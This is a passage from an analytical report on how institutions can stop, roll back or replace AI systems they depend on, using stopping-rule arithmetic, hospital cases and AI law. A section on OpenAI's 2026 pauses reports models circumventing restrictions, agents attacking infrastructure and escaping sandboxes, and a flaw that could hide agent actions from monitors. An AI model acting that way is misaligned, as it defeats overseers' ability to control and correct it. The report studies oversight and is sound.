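- Some participants put tasks off until they could use the models again. A trial that ended on the last day without the system would miss this, so the measurements should continue until the backlog has cleared.
- Others accepted lower quality. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. If managers measured only speed, they might conclude that she hadn't needed the model.
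- One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. Units that volunteer for a trial, or choose its dates, may likewise pick a time when they need the system least.
- The researchers excluded an eleventh person for not following the rules. Staff who quietly use another tool during a trial make the system look easier to give up, which is why workarounds belong among the measurements.

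The benefits office could try this with one reviewer for two weeks. That reviewer would normally handle about 770 claims but could finish only about 185 by hand. The other four reviewers would need 39 of their 41 spare hours to handle the rest, so the office could run the trial only if nobody is ill.

### Preparing a way out

Institutions can prepare for losing or leaving a system in six main ways. These protect against different problems, and an institution that has paid for one can easily overestimate how much it covers.

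| Preparation | Main cost | Dependence it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an earlier version | Storage, security updates and regular tests | Reliance on having a system at all |
| A second supplier | Another contract, and testing and setting thresholds twice | Infrastructure that both suppliers share |
| Application code that works with several models | Engineering time, and giving up features only one model has | Instructions, thresholds and habits fitted to one model |
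| Exit and data-return clauses | Negotiation and perhaps a higher price | The need for people or software that can use the returned data |
| Rehearsed fallbacks | Staff time and slower service during drills | Absences longer than the drill |
| A share of cases kept manual | More hours for every manual case | The shortage of staff to do all the cases |

An institution can keep an earlier version only if it controls the software. When a supplier runs the model on its own computers, the customer usually has no copy to go back to. A saved copy can also stop working even if nobody changes it. The amiodarone alert began to fail because a code changed elsewhere in the hospital's records. An institution that wants to rely on last year's model should run it on current data from time to time. It should also save the settings with the model, so that it doesn't have to reconstruct them from backup tapes.

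A second supplier is less useful as a backup if it relies on the same services or models as the first. Oh and colleagues mention that a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. A second chatbot that used Cloudflare might have gone down at the same time. Two products from different companies may also run on the same underlying model.

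Programmers can make it easier to switch models by putting a layer of code between the application and the model, so that only this layer has to change. The new model may still word its answers differently or produce a different spread of scores, and somebody has to adjust for that. The programmers may also use AI to maintain the code. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) argues that as AI takes over more of software production, it becomes more strategically important to control the knowledge needed to produce software. If an institution's programmers can change the connecting layer only with help from the model they are trying to leave, the institution hasn't gained much independence.

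Besides the original data, which the institution may already have, a useful exit clause should cover the scores, the corrections staff made to them and the settings, all in a format that other software can read. The notice period is just as important. The benefits office can manage for about 18 days without its system, so if the supplier leaves with 30 days' notice, the office has about seven weeks to find a replacement. Public bodies often take longer than that just to choose a supplier. The law may also impose exit duties, but the institution can use the contract to ask for what its particular work requires.

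Fallbacks need rehearsal because a written plan may depend on skills that staff no longer have. Dr. Jayne, a columnist for the health technology site HIStalk, points out that clinicians who have never seen a paper chart will soon outnumber those who have. If the plan is to "go back to paper", many clinicians would have to use paper charts for the first time during an emergency.

Planned maintenance is a good opportunity for a drill. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital that shut down its whole information system from 2:00 to 3:30 one morning, with 1,936 inpatients and four emergency operations in progress. Staff looked up records in one emergency program and wrote prescriptions in another. They issued 22 prescriptions, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds each to complete. The fallback worked,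 but so few prescriptions at night are little evidence of how well it would work on a weekday morning.

### A manual share in the benefits office

Keeping some cases manual gives staff regular practice and gives managers an up-to-date measure of how long the work takes unaided. Suppose the benefits office sets aside 5% of its claims for reviewers to check by hand:

- 5,000 claims at 20 minutes each take 1,667 hours.
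- 95,000 claims at 4 minutes each take 6,333 hours.

Doing 5% of claims by hand raises total review time from 6,667 hours to 8,000, which is exactly what the five reviewers have. Each percentage point adds about 267 hours. The claims done by hand take up 21% of the office's review time.

The office has now used the 1,333 hours that would have covered an 18-day stop. Its reviewers are better prepared to work without the system, but if it fails, a backlog will start to build at once. With a 2% share, review would take 7,200 hours and the remaining 800 would cover a stop of about 11 days. Each reviewer would then do 400 claims a year by hand instead of 1,000. To have both the 5% share and the original reserve, the office would need another 1,333 hours, or most of a sixth reviewer's time.

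The calculation also assumes that reviewers need only 20 minutes. If they are out of practice and need 25, the 5% share takes the total to 8,417 hours, which is more than the office has. It could manage about 3.8% at most. It would be sensible to start with a smaller share, measure how long the reviewers take and then adjust the share.

A computer should pick the manual claims at random before anyone sees a score. If reviewers chose them, they might pick easy ones, and the office would get too optimistic a figure. The system can still score these claims in the background, so the office can look into cases where the reviewer and the system disagree. If the system helps reviewers avoid mistakes, claimants in the manual share face a higher risk of a wrong decision. A hospital would find that risk harder to justify than an office whose mistakes are easy to correct.

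Judging whether 1,000 claims a year, or 400, is enough to keep a reviewer competent requires evidence about skill loss, which this arithmetic doesn't provide. Even with perfect skills, five people couldn't check every claim by hand, so the office would still need more staff if it gave up the system for good, even if it had kept a manual share.

### What institutions do now

Few organisations seem to have practised shutting down their AI systems. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people who work in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt a system after a security incident. Some respondents, such as auditors, may not have known what their operations teams had practised, although it helps in an emergency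 if more than one team knows.

The Mayo Clinic has gone further with Control Tower, whose team sends clinicians colour-coded notices. Yellow means the scores may be out of date and clinicians should use their judgement, and red means they shouldn't use the tool until the team has fixed it. Faust recommends that the procedures also name a contact for each type of problem and set out how staff should work while the model is down. That became important during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the clinic furloughed some IT staff and repairs that normally took a day could take a week.

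Hospitals have also begun to plan for retiring AI tools. *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare* (Sendak, Vidal and colleagues, 2023) mentions a governance process at the University of Wisconsin that had overseen ten introductions of AI software, two removals and one decision not to introduce a tool. Montefiore Health System in New York has more than 80 AI tools in use and nearly 100 more planned. Its chief data and analytics officer, Sudipto Srivastava, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems mastering subtraction in the AI era* that Montefiore is good at addition but "not good at subtraction".

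Montefiore's remedy is to set a target when it approves a tool, such as a number of patient encounters, a gain in productivity or an amount of money. The staff responsible check later whether the tool has met its target, and Srivastava wants to remove tools that fall short. He admits that conversations about this aren't easy, and he doesn't say how many tools have been removed so far.

Setting the target in advance makes it harder to invent a reason for keeping a disappointing tool, but the choice of target also matters. Computer-aided detection in mammography would have met any target for the number of patients it was used on, whether or not it helped them. People may still rely on a tool that misses its target, so Montefiore would need to find out who they are before switching it off.

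## Deciding whether to stop, roll back, replace or carry on

A person who reports odd behaviour in an AI system rarely has proof of a fault. Finding out whether there is one can take days or months, and the institution has to decide what to do in the meantime. If it keeps the system running, a real fault will go on causing harm, but stopping the system disrupts everyone's work and may prove unnecessary.

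### The options

Besides leaving a system on or turning it off, an institution has other options, such as stopping part of what the system does. Some options suit only certain kinds of fault.

| Option | When it makes sense | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on with extra checks | The fault is unlikely or its errors are easy to spot | Staff are too busy to check |
| Stop one function | Only one use of the output looks dangerous | Other people rely on the same faulty output |
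| Stop at one site | The trouble seems local | The fault turns out to be general |
| Advice without action | Staff have the time and skill to judge each case | Staff approve whatever the system suggests |
| Full stop | Serious harm is possible and the fallback works | Nobody has tested the fallback |
| Rollback | The trouble began with a known change to the system | The cause lies outside the system |
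| Replacement | The design doesn't suit the task, but the work still needs a system | It takes too long for an emergency |
| Removal | The system doesn't help even when it works properly | Too few people can do the task |

In the invented benefits office, managers who distrusted the scores could stop referring claims to the investigators and leave the reviewers' screens unchanged. They could also let a reviewer see the score and decide on each referral, so that the score is only advice. That may be less safe than it sounds, because a reviewer with 4 minutes per claim has little time to disagree with the score.

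A rollback is quick, but it won't fix a problem caused by a change in the outside world rather than in the software. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes *dataset shift*, in which a system performs badly because the data it receives differ from the data its developers used. An earlier version of the model may perform just as badly on current patients. The paper's checklist matches remedies to causes. If a hospital changes its diagnostic codes, the paper suggests retraining any model that can't use the new codes directly. After an unexpected event such as a new disease, the hospital may need to switch the model off for a time.

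### A rule for stopping

Suppose the managers suspect that the system has begun to flag honest claimants, who then lose their payments. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the harm done if the system runs until someone confirms the fault, and *C* the loss from interrupting the system's work. If the managers wait and then confirm the fault, they will have to stop the system anyway, so they will still incur *C*.

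| | Fault is real | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | C | C |
| Carry on until the investigation ends | H + C | 0 |

Stopping now costs *C* whatever the investigation finds. Carrying on costs *H + C* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is *p(H + C)*. Stopping is therefore cheaper when *C < p(H + C)*, or

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a suspected fault in the system would cause $10 million of harm if it were real. In the system's first year, the office still employs enough people to review claims by hand, and stopping the system costs $0.2 million in overtime and delays. The managers should stop it if they think there is more than a 2% chance that the fault is real. A few years later, the office has only five reviewers, and stopping costs $3 million. The managers should now stop only if they think the chance is more than 23%. A 10% chance would have justified stopping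 in the first year but no longer does, although the possible harm to claimants is the same.

A simple count confirms the low figure. If an office receives 51 separate warnings, of which one is real, stopping each time costs 51 × $0.2 million, or $10.2 million. Carrying on each time also costs $10.2 million, which covers the harm from the one real fault and the stop that follows it. An office that stops at a probability of 2% should therefore expect about 50 of every 51 stops to be unnecessary. At 23%, about 10 in 13 will be. A manager who orders an unnecessary stop hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and if an institution punishes such managers, soon nobody will order a stop.

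Nobody knows the exact probability of a fault, *p*, but the managers only have to judge whether it is above or below the threshold. If they think a fault is more likely than not, their estimate is above the threshold whether that is 15% or 25%.

Partial stops change the calculation. Suppose that stopping the referrals costs $0.5 million in overpayments that nobody investigates, and prevents 80% of the harm. The rest still happens because the reviewers go on seeing the faulty scores. If the managers confirm the fault, they go on to a full stop at $3 million. The expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

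| Probability that the fault is real | Carry on | Stop referrals only | Full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.65 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 60% | 7.8 | 3.5 | 3 |

The partial stop is cheapest between about 6% and 50%. At 20%, managers following the simple rule would carry on, but only because the rule includes just two choices. An institution that can switch off functions separately can respond to much weaker evidence, which is a good reason to ask for separate switches when buying a system.

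### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, so it can understate *irreversible harm*. It treats a 1% chance of losing $300 million the same as a certain loss of $3 million, even if the larger loss would close the institution for good. Harm to people can also be irreversible. An office can repay a benefit it wrongly withheld, but it can't undo an eviction that followed. Where such harm is possible, it makes sense to stop at a lower probability than the formula gives. Stopping can also do irreversible harm, for example if it causes a doctor to miss a dying patient.

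A second problem is *harm to outsiders*. Claimants would bear most of the $10 million loss. If the office counts only the $2 million it might spend on repayments and lawyers, the probability required to justify stopping rises from 23% to 60%. Managers could apply the formula correctly and still impose a large risk on people who had no part in the decision. The office might also undercount the cost of an interruption, because claimants do the waiting, and so stop too readily.

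The rule also assumes that a stop costs the same now as later. If people come to rely on the system more during the investigation, and a later stop would cost $5 million, the required probability falls to 3/15, or 20%. Waiting is easier to defend if the office uses the time to prepare a fallback. For example, if hiring temporary reviewers would cut the later cost to $1 million, the required probability rises to 3/11, or 27%.

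Before a stop, managers should also ask the investigators how long they need, because the office's spare hours cover about 18 days of reviewing by hand. The office could handle a two-week investigation fairly easily, but a three-month one would overwhelm it.

### Michigan's sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used system from the health records company Epic that scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6. It paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported that there were far too many.

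Wong, Cao and colleagues later tested whether the nurses were right in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They calculated how many alerts the model would generate in four health systems, including Michigan's, at a threshold of 6 and with at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

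It is less clear whether the model was faulty. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made the decision, called the alerts spurious and blamed dataset shift, because a fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had before. Wong and colleagues, whose study didn't measure the model's accuracy, were more cautious. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them might have warranted an alert.

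The committee didn't need to settle this. Karandeep Singh, who headed it and co-wrote both papers, says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses reported alert levels that "felt untenable", and that even well-resourced hospitals have limited capacity to respond. If nurses can't keep up with the alerts, even accurate ones do harm by taking time from other patients, so part of the rule's *H* was already certain.

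Interrupting the model's use probably did little harm. A study of 38,455 Michigan hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019, summarised by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, found that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. It also added little to what clinicians found for themselves. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model caught sepsis that a clinician had missed in 7% of the patients with the condition. The researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may account for some of the gap between their results and Epic's. The results came out in 2021, so the committee may not have had them when it decided.

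Wong and colleagues say that the hospital "paused" the alerts, whereas Finlayson and colleagues say that the committee decided to "decommission" the model. Neither paper reports whether the alerts came back or how patients fared without them. The case is good evidence that a hospital can stop a system quickly based on what its nurses report, but it doesn't show whether stopping was right for patients.

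### Stopping first or keeping the work going

One reason to make stopping the default is that the people who estimate *p* usually run the system. They chose it, know its successes and would have to explain a failure, so they are likely to be optimistic about it. If nobody may stop the system until they prove a fault, that optimism can keep it running. Stopping it until they can show that it is safe gives them a reason to investigate quickly. It also gives outsiders some protection from a decision they can't influence.

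Supporters of stopping first can add that harm is often hard to see. The lead-test alert in Boston was broken for 850 days before anyone repaired it. A system that wrongly clears or ignores people produces few complaints, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that it is safe to carry on.

People who put continuity first reply that stopping a system can also do harm, as it did when the lead alert stopped. If the fallback is a paper procedure that few staff have ever used, it may be worse than the suspected fault. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the usual argument for an off switch assumes people can interrupt a system without creating a greater hazard. They accept that people often can, but expect this to be harder where essential services depend on the system. False alarms are also a problem if they are frequent, because staff may stop reporting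 problems if every report halts the work.

That is a serious objection to stopping a system without a fallback, but it gives the least prepared institutions the best excuse for carrying on, because a stop costs them the most. The benefits office raised its own interruption cost from $0.2 million to $3 million by letting reviewers go. Claimants didn't agree to that, but they bear the extra risk that the higher threshold allows.

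It seems best to base the default on whether staff have recently shown that they can work without the system. If they have, the institution should stop the system whenever there is a credible report of serious harm. If they haven't, a partial stop is usually the better first step. The institution should also treat the missing fallback as a fault and set a date for fixing it, so that it can't use the same excuse for avoiding a full stop next time.

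### Carrying on for too long

The rule does not include money already spent. If the probability of a fault, the harm and the interruption cost are the same, the decision should be the same for a system that cost $20 million to install as for one that cost $20,000. People find this hard to accept. Psychologists use the term *escalation of commitment* for investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested.

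In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students played executives deciding which of a company's two divisions should get extra research money. Students who had made the first choice themselves and then learned that their division was doing badly gave it more in the next round than students who had taken over someone else's choice. A hospital board may not behave like students allocating imaginary money, but letting someone who didn't buy the system decide whether to keep it may be an inexpensive precaution.

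Managers who keep a doubtful system may be defending their reputation, or they may have correctly judged that stopping it would do more damage. An outsider can easily mistake the second case for escalation. Asking the managers for their estimates of *p*, *H* and *C* helps to tell the two apart. If they answer with the system's price or the years of effort behind it, escalation is more likely.

Decisions also depend on pressures other than evidence. In *Disentangling rhetoric and reality*, Robert, Harlock and Williams (2014) questioned 30 experts on withdrawing health services, over three rounds in which the experts could revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts strongly agreed that safety and quality, clinical effectiveness and cost-effectiveness should decide what to close. The factors they most agreed on as deciding closures in practice were budget pressure, government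 intervention and the cost or condition of buildings. The experts recommended a strong leadership team, clear reasons for the change and the early involvement of senior clinicians. These are opinions, and 20 of the 30 experts worked in the United Kingdom. Still, they suggest that cost may lead an institution to keep a harmful system or drop a useful one.

### Triggers fixed in advance

An institution can limit both problems by agreeing beforehand on the conditions under which it will stop. Agreement is easier to reach before anyone knows whose project will suffer, and it spares junior staff from arguing for a stop during a crisis.

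The choice of measure matters a lot. Suppose the 24 hospitals had agreed to review the sepsis model if alerts rose by a quarter. In the third week of the pandemic, counting from each system's first case, there were 1,042 alerts a day, only 9% more than the 953 three weeks before it. Alerts wouldn't have reached the trigger until the following week. The share of patients with an alert had already risen from 9% to 15%, so a trigger based on that share would have been met a week earlier. Michigan acted at about the time the slower trigger would have been met. These are averages over all the hospitals, though, and somebody choosing a trigger in 2019 wouldn't have known which measure would move first.

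OpenAI adopted a stricter kind of trigger in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's models during training and testing. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt amounts to setting a low required *p*, which is reasonable if pausing one training run does little harm compared with a serious breach.

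An incident on 20 September tested such arrangements at the company. According to Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026), the monitors raised an alert at 10:02 about a research model that had got around its internet restrictions. A human reviewer confirmed the alert three minutes later, but the run continued until 12:34. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left people confused about whether it was supposed to stop at all. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

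The detection worked well, and the delay came afterwards. An automatic stop can make people slower to act, because each may assume that it has dealt with the problem or that there is a reason it hasn't. A trigger therefore needs a named person to check that the system has stopped, and someone with clear authority to stop it by hand.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

AI companies also build their own work around their models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal support channel also fell. Colleagues who used to answer these questions may get out of practice,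 which would make it harder to stop using the agents later. The dependence isn't complete, since over half of the agents' successful 4-to-8-hour tasks still needed a human to step in at least once.

OpenAI stopped parts of this work several times during the year, for different reasons. In July it disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the model kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models had given up, and that tests before its release to staff hadn't revealed this. The company built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks each session as a whole and can pause it.

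Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and the company judged the actions they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks up to the July disclosure. The replay was a sensible test, but it could only cover failures that someone had already noticed, and OpenAI assessed the results itself. Infobae also reports that an internal model, possibly the same one, was out of service for two weeks after an incident in May. The security team disabled the entire staff's access keys as a precaution, which interrupted people who had nothing to do with the model.

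A larger stop began on 20 July, after the company found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company shut down the service that ran code for training and paused other runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly. Staff then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could resume, and gave safety and alignment research priority in the move to more secure computers. The company stopped *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release.

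OpenAI says the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing needed to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The company would have had to pay for that investigation even without a pause, so the estimate doesn't measure *C*.

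The best evidence on how much an interruption disrupts work comes from a later restriction. On 7 August OpenAI limited its new Astra model to more secure computers because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, apparently because researchers found other uses for the machines. This offset about 85% of the drop, so total allocation fell by only about 2%.

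This suggests that stopping one model is much less disruptive when people can turn to another, but the figures measure computing power, not results. A researcher who switches to an older model may use as much computing power on less valuable work. The figures are also weak evidence of how much daily work depends on AI agents. The count of 3.1 agent workdays comes from mid-August, while Astra was restricted, so researchers clearly still had agents.

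The September pause went further. After the incident on the 20th, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. Before restarting, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap in the network restrictions and carry out further attacks on their own defences. The company also decided never to resume training the model involved.

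The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October. The 11 days are counted from 20 September, but OpenAI decided to pause everything else somewhat later, so most of the work was idle for less time. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its closed environments. They succeeded by using previously unknown software flaws, which the company repaired before restarting. Meeting only the first condition, closing the known gap, would have left these other flaws in place.

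OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, had reported several weaknesses in the company's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its working safeguards, but that METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. The public has less need to rely on the company's word if outsiders can check the conditions before a restart as well as after it.

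### A right to stop without the ability

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that dependence on a system could eventually leave people unable to choose to stop it. An organisation may keep both the legal authority to stop the system and physical access to it, yet find stopping harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. As people hand over more tasks, they may lose the knowledge and resources they would need to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki don't regard this as inevitable, and say that independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions can all make stopping easier.

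The stopping rule helps show how this could happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. If the interruption cost grew to $90 million while the possible harm stayed at $10 million, stopping would be justified only if the probability of a fault were at least 90%. Below that, managers would be right, on their own figures, to carry on, even with a system that was probably faulty. The rule also assumes that they will stop once they have confirmed a fault, which becomes doubtful when costs are that high. If the remaining harm is less than the cost of a stop, they may decide to live with the fault, and the right to stop could then reasonably be called empty.

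An institution can also be able to stop using an AI system but not want to. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people may be tempted to keep enjoying the benefits of an AI system instead of telling it to shut down. Staff who can't work without a system need training and more colleagues, but a regulator or a court may have to intervene if managers refuse to give it up.

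Conitzer proposes giving an advanced AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it could escape its restrictions, it would use that ability to switch itself off. He warns that the AI might fail to shut itself down for years, become essential, and then succeed, harming the people who depend on it. They could perhaps go back to a slightly less capable version, provided the damage wasn't too immediate. However, if the AI had succeeded because of a new discovery, older versions might be able to use it to shut themselves down too. Rollback has the same weakness in a hospital whose patient population has changed, because the older model would be used on that same population.

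Both papers are conceptual, and neither describes a case in which an institution tried to stop a system and found that it couldn't. OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the strong form of the argument, since a company that relied heavily on its models stopped the most capable ones more than once, at considerable expense. But the stops were short or partial, and other models could take over some of the work, so they are weak evidence about how an organisation would manage without any AI for several months.

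Older public systems don't settle the question either, because the agencies behind robodebt and MiDAS may have been unwilling to stop rather than unable. To show that an institution was unable to stop, a researcher would need to find one that had confirmed a serious fault and had the authority and the will to stop, but kept the system running or had to restart it because the work couldn't be done any other way.

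## Who may order a stop and what the law requires

Some institutions have the right to stop an AI system but can't operate without it. In others, staff could easily switch the system off, but nobody knows whose decision that is, or the people who can see the harm have no say. A few laws are meant to settle who decides, but they contain little about what should happen after a system is stopped.

### More than a switch

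In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a subway station near Boston, and the steps caught his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator caught another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

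Two incidents can't prove that the campaign made the difference, but the button was there both times. Perez, who describes both, divides the institutional practice of stopping into four questions:

- What can people interrupt, how quickly, and with what side effects?
- Who may interrupt it, and against whose objection?
- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts, an expert's or anybody's?

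In older industries, who may order a stop depends on the dangers involved. Anyone may stop an escalator, because the danger is plain to see and stopping is usually safe. Shutting down a refinery abruptly can cause an explosion, so the decision requires more training. After a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

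In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway used small explosive charges on the rails to signal drivers to stop. If no further signal followed the bang, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. Hospital staff do the opposite when they assume that nothing is wrong because an alert system is silent.

When the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts, it was able to switch them off, a committee had the authority to do so, and the nurses' reports were enough evidence. The invented benefits office could write similar rules in advance. For example, the rules could let the manager on duty stop referrals to the investigators if reviewers overturn an unusual number of flagged claims, and could count complaints from claimants as evidence too.

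AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software, make the first two questions harder. One company may run the model, another the program that acts on its output, and a third the computers. Stopping the model doesn't cancel an order the program has already sent, and everyone else can still use the model if only the program is stopped. An institution can end its own use of such an agent, but it may need several companies' help to halt everything the agent has started.

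### What stopped harmful systems

Perez tested his ideas on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents by what had stopped the system and what could have. He removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80%. In the other 241, a company or other private body withdrew the system in 76 cases, government bodies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms and cloud companies cut off access in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in the remaining 32.

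In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing way to stop the system. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Journalists and litigants challenged its accuracy and its treatment of Black defendants, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to go on using it at sentencing, with some cautions.

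The balance between law and technology depends heavily on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

For the 80% figure, Perez counted a stop only if it interrupted the harm. A shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days after one ran into a small child in 2016, but this counts as "no stop" because the harm was already over. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a system that somebody quietly stopped in time.

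The 506 figure is less reliable. In 80% of incidents, the two language models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on what could have stopped it in only 60%. Perez settled the disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance. He also checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the answer in 5, so both models can be wrong even when they agree. He has no figure for how often they agreed on whether authority or technology was missing.

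The headline result also depends partly on how the study classifies deepfakes and other AI-made content that spreads through online platforms. The study counted these cases as lacking legal authority, although it also recorded that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance. Excluding all informational harms lowers the share of cases lacking authority only from 80% to 78%, but moving all 236 of them from the authority category to the technology category would lower it to 43%. That is an extreme assumption, because not all of them involve platform content.

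Whoever runs a system can usually switch it off, so in many of these cases "missing" authority probably means that nobody else could make the owner do it. The finding therefore matters much less to a hospital manager deciding about the hospital's own software than to a patient, a benefit claimant or a regulator who wants somebody else's system stopped.

### Seven sets of rules out of forty

Perez also looked for stopping requirements in 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding one: the EU AI Act, a Californian law, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. The 40 include 13 similar American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting those 13 as one would make the result seven out of 28, which is still low.

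Of the seven laws, only Vietnam's, South Korea's and the EU AI Act provide for stopping a system that is already running. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities order a suspension themselves. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because no single agency is responsible for it.

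No American law written for AI lets the government stop a running system. In June 2026, when the government wanted to keep two of Anthropic's models from foreigners, it used export controls.

The survey leaves out laws about existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. A hospital or bank may also have duties to stop a system, or to plan for losing it, under rules that don't mention AI.

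### The EU AI Act

The Act divides responsibility among several parties, including the *provider*, which develops a system or puts its own name on one, and the *deployer*, which is the institution that uses the system.

| Article | Who acts | When | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Before supplying a high-risk system | Build in a way for the person overseeing it to bring it to a safe halt |
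| 26 | Deployer | It has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions | Suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority |
| 79 | National authority | A system presents a risk and breaks the rules | Require correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most, and act itself if the company doesn't |
| 82 | National authority | A high-risk system follows the rules but still presents a risk | Require the company to remove the risk |
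| 93 | European Commission | Where necessary, for a general-purpose model such as the one behind a chatbot | Require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers. Recall can include disabling a system that institutions already use, so a deployer may lose it because of an order addressed to the supplier. A provider that ignores a demand under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

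Articles 14 and 26 don't bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as deciding on benefits, credit or job applications, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of products covered by other EU safety laws (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Perez gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 82, so authorities may have some powers over a risky system before it must have a stop function.

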